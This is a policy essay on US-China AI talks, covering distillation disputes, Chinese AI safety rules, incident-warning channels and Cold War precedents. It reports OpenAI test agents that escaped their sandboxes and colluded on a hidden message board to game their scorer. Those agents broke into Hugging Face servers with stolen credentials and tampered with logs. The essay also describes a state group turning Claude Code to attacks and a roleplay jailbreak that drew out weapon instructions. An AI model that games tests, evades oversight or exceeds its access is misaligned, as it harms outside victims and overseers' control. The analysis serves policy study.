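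Some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Chinese models to produce answers suggesting a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave its name as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Models can also learn such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online, so these answers do not prove deliberate copying. Taken with the account data, they make it very likely that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but the government's role is much less certain.

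### Beijing's denial and its offer of talks

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September. In National Law Review's translation (*China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*), the ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports showed that they distilled Chinese models. It also accused the security agencies of using state power on behalf of a few private companies.

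The charge of double standards is weaker than it looks. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distil it, while the American companies' terms of use forbid what the advisory describes. The ministry seems to have anticipated this objection, because it also complained that American developers put unfair geographical restrictions in their user agreements. That complaint is odd if no Chinese company broke those restrictions. The ministry's earlier denial, in July after accusations about Kimi K3, has a similar problem. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* observed that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

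The September statement ended by saying that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, as the two presidents had agreed, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported both points to foreign readers. In the translation used by NDTV Profit's *China 'Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models*, the ministry warned against action to "contain and suppress" these companies, treating the advisory as another case of containment. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was milder, asking Washington to stop making false allegations and saying the two countries should "step up cooperation", according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on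 September 9, 2026* (2026).

Washington also mixed threats with plans for talks. CNN reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. The two governments nonetheless announced the dialogue later that month.

### How distillation affects testing and limits

The Chinese companies allegedly broke American companies' terms of use, but Beijing never promised Washington that it would prevent distillation. The episode is so far weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat an agreement than a broken treaty would be. It does show that Chinese companies will probably take what they can from American ones, and that Beijing is unlikely to stop them without something in return.

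Testing a closed model thoroughly takes many questions, and a tester who keeps the answers can use them to train another model, a practice known as distillation. An American developer that suspects Chinese laboratories of distillation might share its test questions with them but would hesitate to give them access to its models.

A Chinese laboratory checking the safety of an American model also could not be sure it had tested the real one, because of sensible defences against distillation. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the companies could send such users to weaker models without telling them.

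Distillation affects limits on AI development in two opposite ways. It could let a Chinese company make progress that its own computing power would not allow, so an agreement that limited only computing power would leave out an important way to advance. But if distillation really is the core of Chinese development, Chinese companies would run short of better models to learn from during an American pause. They could catch up but would find it hard to overtake. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", AP reported.

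American officials cannot consistently believe both that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models and that China would race into the lead as soon as American companies slowed down. Chinese developers also do original research, so a pause would still carry some risk, but that risk is smaller the more they depend on distillation.

Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a copied model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic warns that if its developer then releases it openly, dangerous abilities will spread beyond any government's control. Washington, too, sometimes mixes political concerns with safety. When Kratsios, the White House science adviser, raised the loss of safeguards in an April memo, he was worried about guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China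 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Chinese safety rules and research

Some Chinese developers and researchers do work on AI safety, so the accusation that China only talks about it is wrong if taken literally. In its *State of AI Safety in China* report, released in July 2026, Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results. It also found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had risen by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

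In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models, including American ones, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, where red meant the developer should suspend the model's development or release. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks.

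Chinese regulation is in some ways stricter than American regulation. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator before offering the Chinese public a chatbot. No American federal law requires anything similar. But the assessments largely concern the content of a model's answers. Chinese authorities still focus more on political content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

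China's rules on catastrophic AI risks tend to be advisory. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the national risk framework reached its third version in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the second version was not binding, although it previewed technical standards and perhaps regulations to come. By contrast, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that China's final rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. For AI agents, it describes a standards body's 90-page report, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards.

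Some Chinese institutions publish unflattering results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank also ranked loss of control from human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Americans who fear loss of control may worry more about that ranking than about any lack of papers.

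The leading American developers disclose more about their models' dangerous abilities than Chinese developers do. With each major model, OpenAI and Anthropic publish a safety document, usually called a system card, that includes test results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. But the American record is uneven. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card. California's SB 53 requires risk plans, but most other disclosure is voluntary.

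A published evaluation shows that a company ran a test, but not that it would have delayed the model over a bad result or that it published every result. A paper on loss of control shows that its authors understand the problem, but they may work at a university with no say over what DeepSeek releases. The 60% rise in papers is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast Chinese AI research grew overall. All of this applies to American publications too.

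A developer's decisions are better evidence of its conduct when they could hurt its business. In September Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, and in October it reported that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyber offence. Holding back a model or some of its functions can lose a company customers, so these decisions are modest evidence that the companies take safety seriously. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could check that the restrictions worked.

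### How well regulated Chinese models are

Late in 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, tried to get Chinese models to break their own rules. He was responding to scientists who had praised China's AI governance in the journal *Nature*, one of whom had called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world. Colville used a well-known trick, asking the model to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both gave instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. People had used the same trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had since blocked it. OpenAI closed the China Media Project's accounts after a single attempt.

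Such tricks, known as jailbreaks, still work on models everywhere, but some models take more effort to break than others. Colville's jailbreak took about five minutes, while experts at Britain's AI Security Institute had needed up to seven hours to break some models. DeepSeek had reported that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. It said that an extra control system fixed the problem, but Colville got his answers through DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running. DeepSeek had therefore published an honest safety result without solving the problem.

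Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety testing. This may explain why Chinese developers run fewer elaborate evaluations, but not why they failed to block a trick that had been public for three years.

China Media Project thinks the cause is political, because Chinese companies and local governments have often put growth targets ahead of safety rules, as they did with environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s. It cites the recent example of Hello Auto, a self-driving car company that planned to have 70,000 vehicles on the road by 2027. One of the company's test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province, although a co-founder had called safety a priority and China had several standards for such cars.

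Colville tested only a few prompts on models that are now old, and later evidence is mixed. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold. A narrower version of the American suspicion seems right. China regulates AI heavily, but it has put much more effort into controlling political content than into preventing catastrophes.

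If Washington and Beijing both promised to keep certain abilities out of public models, Chinese companies might break the promise through neglect even if Beijing meant to keep it. That risk is a reason for Washington to be cautious about accepting limits. It is also a reason to share testing methods, because laboratories with weak safeguards have the most to learn.

### Whether Beijing would hide an accident

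Schaefer of Trivium China expects that Beijing would at first restrict information about an AI accident because of how it responded to COVID-19. In January 2020, a Shanghai team published the virus's genome without official permission, about a week after Chinese laboratories had decoded it. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the virus.

In 2020, local officials hid bad news from the public and from Beijing, while national authorities controlled what foreigners could learn. An AI company or a provincial government could likewise hide an accident from the ministry responsible for the incident channel, leaving even an honest official in Beijing with nothing to report. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a new article on AI in China's Cybersecurity Law calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight but creates no new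 binding obligations for developers. The article therefore does not by itself require a company to report an accident.

An AI incident could be easier to hide than the virus, which was bound to spread and so reveal itself. If a model tried to escape from a Chinese laboratory and failed, it might leave no trace abroad, and Beijing could hide the near miss indefinitely. But if a Chinese AI agent broke into American computers, its victims might notice before any Chinese official contacted Washington. Beijing would then have a strong reason to explain quickly, because Washington might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

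The fear of concealment therefore applies mainly to incident warnings, and more to near misses than to accidents that cross the border. It is not a good reason to refuse a channel, since an occasional warning is better than none. But the channel could mislead American officials if they treat silence as evidence that nothing has happened. China has reason to be just as careful about American silence, since neither government is likely to voluntarily disclose an accident in a secret military programme.

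The same fear of concealment is more serious for agreements that limit AI training. A government that would hide an accident might also hide a forbidden training run, and the other side would be harmed much more by failing to detect the training run.

### Chips and influence

Some evidence supports Washington's suspicion that Beijing would use talks to get access to technology. Chinese contacts told Asia Society that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance, and the goodwill gesture they requested most was removing companies from the American lists. They said this would require little of Washington and be highly symbolic for Beijing. This is ordinary bargaining, and they were open about it, but it gives American officials a reason to ask what Beijing will want in return for any offer on safety.

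Washington's suspicion about Chinese influence centres on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. When China proposed it in July 2025, the details were vague, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organization would represent China and its allies at the United Nations and elsewhere, while China's cyberspace regulator would focus on domestic rules.

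Chinese documents clearly show an interest in influence. According to China Media Project, the government's 2017 plan for AI listed a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. An expert commentary published with a recent version of the national risk framework said the framework would help win foreign trust and so lay "the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) warns that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A country that adopted those standards for safety could also import some of the censorship.

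But a government can want both influence and safety. If foreigners will buy Chinese AI only when they trust it, exporters have a commercial reason to make it safer. American companies also want to write the world's AI rules, as Anthropic's scenario for 2028 shows. The Trump administration has rejected central control of AI by international bodies, which makes it easier for a Chinese-led body to attract members.

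Despite this, the two governments can still exchange views without joining each other's organisations. The problem matters more for shared testing. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. He was speaking at the first meeting of a new AI safety standards group, which he chairs. One of its vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. An American agency that recognised a Chinese certificate as a whole might be endorsing a test of political obedience as well as safety. It could avoid this by recognising individual tests, such as whether an agent stops when told to.

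## The shared interest in preventing attacks on one's own systems

A government does not have to think well of another to want its own hospitals and power stations to keep running. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) bases its case for talks on this point, arguing that the two countries need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. For warnings about AI incidents, the argument has three premises:

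1. Attackers and runaway AI agents that neither government controls can damage computer systems in both countries.
2. A warning reduces the harm to the country that receives it, whatever the sender's motives.
3. Giving the warning costs the sender little.

If all three premises hold, governments that barely trust each other should still exchange warnings, which fits the earlier calculation that warnings require little trust. But the premises only show that the receiver gains. The sender also needs a reason, such as hope for warnings in return or fear that the other side will blame it for an attack it did not order. Fear of blame is probably the stronger motive, since it applies even to a government that never expects to need a warning itself.

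### Whether both countries are exposed

The best documented incident began in July 2026 during a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computers. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for solutions to their test tasks, getting in with access credentials that its users had left exposed online. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single process on one server to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

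Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack grew out of their attempts to fool the program that scored their answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, and described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was wasted because the scoring program did not make the check they were trying to get around.

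Foreign governments are exposed too. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

Neither victim was Chinese, so these incidents show only indirectly that China is at risk. The agents targeted Hugging Face because of what it might store, and they could have targeted a Chinese platform with the same files. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so a future runaway agent could come from a Chinese laboratory.

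China also has to worry about agents that its own citizens install. According to Chan, officials issued their warning about OpenClaw after many people in China had used it to automate tasks on their computers, where it could leak data. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, reports that Anthropic limited access to a small group because most of the flaws the model had found had not yet been fixed.

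Both governments reacted to Mythos within weeks or months. The Trump administration began considering whether to review new models before their release, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May, including threats from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. In China, besides the security chief's warning about critical infrastructure, there was also concern that an American security company had used AI to build an experimental tool for quickly taking over accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. The company did not release the tool.

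These reactions were less alike than they seem. Two governments can be alarmed by the same model while each partly fears the other. The Treasury official spoke of terrorists and criminals gaining dangerous abilities, while the Chinese security chief spoke of adversaries and pointed to American models.

Chan nonetheless sees cyberattacks and runaway AI as the dangers the two countries could most easily agree on. He argues that neither wants terrorists to create viruses with AI, and that neither wants an autonomous system to hack its companies by accident. He proposes that each side start by acknowledging how the other sees the risks, and leave debates over a global slowdown or an arms control treaty for later. He expects suspicion to make any agreement difficult, because each country fears that the other will use AI to improve its weapons.

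The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing has a further motive, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American laboratory under pressure from investors than from a Chinese one. The known incidents fit this view, since the runaway agents in them came from American companies. But American companies also publish more about their failures, so Chinese accidents may be less visible. If the pattern continues, Washington would send most of the warnings to Beijing, and members of Congress might well ask what the United States was getting in return.

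### Whether a warning helps the receiver

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to strange activity in its own network, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI learned it was to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

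By then the break-in had been over for a week, so OpenAI's message could not prevent it. But Hugging Face learned from the message who the attacker was and that OpenAI was shutting down the tests. Such information is useful to a company, and to a government it could matter more than prevention, because a government that does not know who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the program that supplied software packages. They repaired it and restarted the tests two days later, but the agents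 got out again the next day.

A warning to Hugging Face on 5 July might have prevented the attack. But a rule requiring warnings only after serious harm would not have applied, because the damage OpenAI had found was to its own systems. Warnings about near misses can therefore help the receiver most, but governments and companies also have the strongest reasons to keep them quiet.

Whether a warning helps also depends partly on the sender's motives. A hostile government could send a false alarm to make the other side shut down a working system, or describe an espionage operation as an accident. The receiver is safest relying on claims it can check. If Washington says that an attacker has stolen certain passwords, Chinese engineers can change those passwords and check their own records for any use of them. A claim that nobody ordered the attack is harder to check, so Beijing has to decide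 whether to believe it.

### What a warning costs the sender

Admitting an accident can bring legal and political trouble for the company that caused it. After the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI and some members of Congress demanded hearings, according to the Center for American Progress. A company that expects this will want its lawyers to review a warning before sending it, especially one addressed to a foreign government.

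How much a company loses by warning a victim depends on what the victim already knows. OpenAI lost little by telling Hugging Face about a break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. It would have lost much more by reporting an escape that nobody outside the company had noticed. Companies therefore have the least to lose when a warning comes too late to prevent anything, which considerably weakens the argument from shared interest. The argument still holds for explaining an attack afterwards, but governments would need reporting laws to get early warnings.

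Before the September talks, Reuters reported an American proposal to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This would spare the governments most of the work, but the company with the most to lose from sharing information would decide whether to share it. The Center for American Progress thought the proposal was insufficient and wanted American officials to begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and taking questions. The briefing would reveal little new information because OpenAI has already published most of the details. It would also give each side practice in asking and answering questions before an accident that involves them both.

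Paul Triolo told VOA that whether an incident channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. If one government leaked an embarrassing warning to the press, the other would probably not send another.

### Warnings between governments that hack each other

Each government accuses the other of attacking its systems, whereas the argument treats attackers as third parties. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people made only a few decisions. Anthropic favours a hard line on China and outsiders could not check its attribution, but such a campaign would fit older American accusations.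 US agencies have said that Chinese state hackers hid in American power, water and transport networks to prepare for a conflict, which Beijing denies. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time.

If these accusations are even partly true, each government employs people who would want the information in a good warning. Anthropic's list of unrepaired flaws would help China protect its hospitals, but it would also help Chinese hackers attack American ones. A similar list from China would likewise help the United States both defend its own systems and attack Chinese ones. An agency that discovers a flaw in software its rival uses may also prefer to keep it secret for its own operations, even though this leaves users in its own country exposed if they run the same software.

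Talks can also serve intelligence purposes, and some Americans recommend them for that reason. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking to Chinese officials gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She then asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

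Chu's argument may persuade an American who thinks talks are a favour to Beijing, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say as little as possible in those talks. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts already worry that joint testing could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies and on the industrial or government data they hold.

The usual reply is that terrorists, criminals and accidents threaten both countries however much their governments spy on each other. Geopolitechs points out that if only one country restricted access to its most dangerous models, terrorist groups could get similar abilities from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. They also repeat a warning by the scholars S. Alex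 Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack on China's factories could disrupt the world economy as COVID-19 did. An attack by a criminal gang on those factories could therefore hurt Americans who buy Chinese goods.

This reply shows that the common threats are real, but sharing information about them is still a problem. If a warning about terrorists reveals an unrepaired flaw, spies can use that flaw too. The victim of an attack also cannot always tell whether the attacker is a criminal or a government agent, and may suspect that a warning about "criminals" is cover for the sender's own hackers.

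Some information, however, is much less dangerous to share because it loses its value to an attacker once the receiver acts on it. A stolen password is useless after its owner changes it. Knowing the address an attack came from helps the victim block it but gives a hacker almost nothing. Both governments could share such information even while hacking each other. The objection is decisive only against sharing weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

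### An American agent and a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American laboratory is testing a new agent, which escapes onto the internet. While looking for files that might help with its task, the agent breaks into a server in China that holds a hospital's patient records. It sends the server so many requests that it stops working, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away. Chan gave VOA a very similar example of an incident that the two governments would probably want to cover: an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents overloaded one of the company's own servers with requests.

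The hospital notices at once, but it knows only that its records are gone, and the laboratory may not notice anything. After the Hugging Face attack ended, six days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, and that alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Those agents also tried to tamper with logs, so a laboratory's own records may be misleading. In this example the laboratory finds out sooner. Its monitoring system raises an alarm on Wednesday, and its engineers trace the agent to a Chinese address on Thursday morning.

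The laboratory now has to report the incident to its own government. California's SB 53 requires a report to the state, but California does not communicate with the Chinese government. As Triolo said, the United States would need a federal rule that names the agency to receive such reports and sets a deadline in hours. Without such a rule, the company's lawyers might wait until they knew the full damage. China needs a matching rule so that the official who receives the American message can find the right hospital. The laboratory reports to the American agency on Thursday evening.

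Whether the agency sends a message depends on the threshold. Triolo's likely trigger, an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country, would require one immediately. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Under a threshold based on harm, the Americans might first have to learn that the server belonged to a hospital, which so far only the Chinese know. Access is therefore an easier test for the sender to apply. It would also produce many more warnings, though the governments could send the minor ones together once a month.

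Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. News of an incident at a single hospital would probably not go beyond lower-level officials unless patients died and the Chinese public found out why.

On Friday morning the American agency sends its message, giving the time of the break-in, the address it came from, the address of the Chinese server and the password the agent used. The agency also says that the agent acted without instructions and that the laboratory shut it down on Wednesday night, and it names someone to call. Chinese engineers can check the technical details against their own records within hours, but they cannot verify that the agent acted without instructions. Even Wijk and colleagues, working inside OpenAI, had only six days to examine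 what the company's agents had done.

The agency leaves out the model's design, its test results and anything else that would help a competitor. Its hardest decision is whether to disclose the flaw that let the agent in. If American hospitals run the same software, describing the flaw to Beijing could endanger them, but saying nothing would leave the Chinese hospital open to the next attacker. OpenAI faced a similar problem on 6 July, when it reported a flaw to the software's maker so that the maker could fix it. The American agency could do the same and tell Beijing only how to block the attack until the repair is ready.

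### How silence could look like an attack

From Monday to Friday, Chinese investigators have only the break-in as evidence, so they face the problem Xiao Qian described of distinguishing a malfunction from an attack.

Suppose the investigators trace the break-in to an American address and think there is a 30% chance that the US government ordered it. (The numbers here are illustrative.) They expect Washington to send a warning within four days after 80% of accidents, and a false warning after 10% of deliberate attacks, to disguise them. In 100 such cases, 30 would be deliberate attacks, 27 of them without a warning, and 70 would be accidents, 14 of them without a warning. If four days pass without a warning, the chance that the attack was deliberate rises to 27 in 41, or 66%. If a warning arrives, the chance falls to 3 in 59, or 5%.

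Without a channel, the investigators would not have expected a message, and silence would have left their estimate at 30%. An incident channel can therefore make a crisis worse if the receiving side overestimates how often an accident will be followed by a prompt warning. If the investigators knew how slowly laboratories discover escapes, and so expected a prompt warning after only 20% of accidents, silence would raise their estimate to about 33%.

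The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing not to treat silence in the first days as evidence of guilt, and by using the channel for questions as well as warnings. On Tuesday Beijing could have asked whether any American laboratory had lost control of an agent, and Washington could have told companies to search their records. OpenAI and Hugging Face established what had happened by sharing their findings in this way, after OpenAI had found the stolen credentials and Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI computer. A refusal to answer a direct question would be much better evidence of guilt than silence before anyone had asked.

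### Technical subjects that rivals can share

The hospital example suggests that some kinds of knowledge are safer to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of joint research on AI safety. The work could advance frontier AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The table gives the paper's ratings for four areas of work.

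| Area | Advances frontier AI | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
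| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols appear to be the safest area for cooperation because they mostly write down what both sides already know. They include common standards for what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which information about it. However, Bucknall and colleagues note that states sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies, which is more a commercial risk than a military one.

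Evaluations are riskier because a good test is designed to draw out a model's best possible performance, and the methods used can also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Testing how well a model carries out cyberattacks also requires expert knowledge of them. Rivals could more safely cooperate on testing whether models give false or biased answers. These ratings are informed judgements, and the researchers did not weigh them against the benefits of cooperation, so a riskier area could still be worth pursuing.

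Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, and marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance. They rated the overlap on a subject strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or priorities.

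The American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on the need for reliable systems, on telling users how a system works, on using AI to improve safety, and on bringing together companies, experts and officials. They overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing. For instance, both countries' documents stressed the need to prevent theft of a model's parameters, but the American ones contained much more about AI that escapes human control. The documents overlapped only weakly on disclosing information about AI systems to outsiders, which is a bad sign for incident reporting because it depends on companies telling someone else what went wrong.

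Both governments worry about cyberattacks, but that does not make it safe for them to work together on preventing them, because each has reasons to hide what it knows. The study's documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. The study therefore provides little evidence of how either government sees AI after Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

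The two papers share a lead author, Saad Siddiqui, and their recommendations on testing are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss how to evaluate models for abilities that matter to national security, and how to keep those abilities from terrorists and criminals. Bucknall and colleagues put such evaluations among the riskier areas for cooperation. Officials can follow both by agreeing on which abilities to test for and which results should alarm them, while each country keeps its own tests secret.

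The Center for American Progress goes further, proposing that both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI and on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. This requires no trust in Beijing, provided that the research only makes models safer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both safer and more capable. An American laboratory that published the next such method would therefore also help its Chinese competitors.

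## Past agreements between rivals who distrusted each other

The United States has published safety ideas for a rival's benefit before. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so Americans stood to gain from Soviet locks whatever the Soviet government thought of the United States.

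McNaughton explained the principle without giving the engineering details. Moscow promised nothing in return, and Americans could not inspect Soviet weapons to see whether the Soviets had adopted the idea. Soviet engineers later built their own controls, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced them.

The US government was less forthcoming with China. Chinese specialists showed interest in the locks when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited their test site in the early 1980s. Agnew wanted to help but could not persuade the US government, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). By 1994, Los Alamos scientists thought China might have got help from Russia instead.

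Sharing the idea of a coded lock with a rival makes its weapons safer without making them more destructive. The details of a modern lock are more sensitive because engineers build it deep into the warhead. AI developers face a similar choice between publishing a general safety method and explaining how they built it into their best model.

### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. They chose teleprinters over telephones because leaders are less likely to misunderstand a written message than a spoken one, and have more time to think before they reply. Neither side promised to tell the truth or even to answer. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so both governments knew the line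 worked.

Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, because Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

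The hotline therefore carried threats as well as reassurances, and both governments kept it. President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Nobody knows whether the hotline prevented a war, but an incident channel for AI would carry explanations like Johnson's message about the *Liberty*.

### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and sometimes aimed guns at each other or cut across each other's paths. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. In May 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, shining searchlights onto their bridges or launching objects towards them. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, so the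 agreement left a good deal to the captains' judgement.

Breaches were easy to detect because a crew can see when someone aims a gun at their ship. Each navy reported breaches through its attachés, and the two navies met every year to review the complaints. Officers who had commanded ships ran these meetings and kept them out of the newspapers.

The first major test came in October 1973, when well over 100 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war. They shadowed each other for days without a serious collision. The navies continued to consult each other after the invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, when many other contacts had stopped. Breaches continued, but dangerous ones became rarer.

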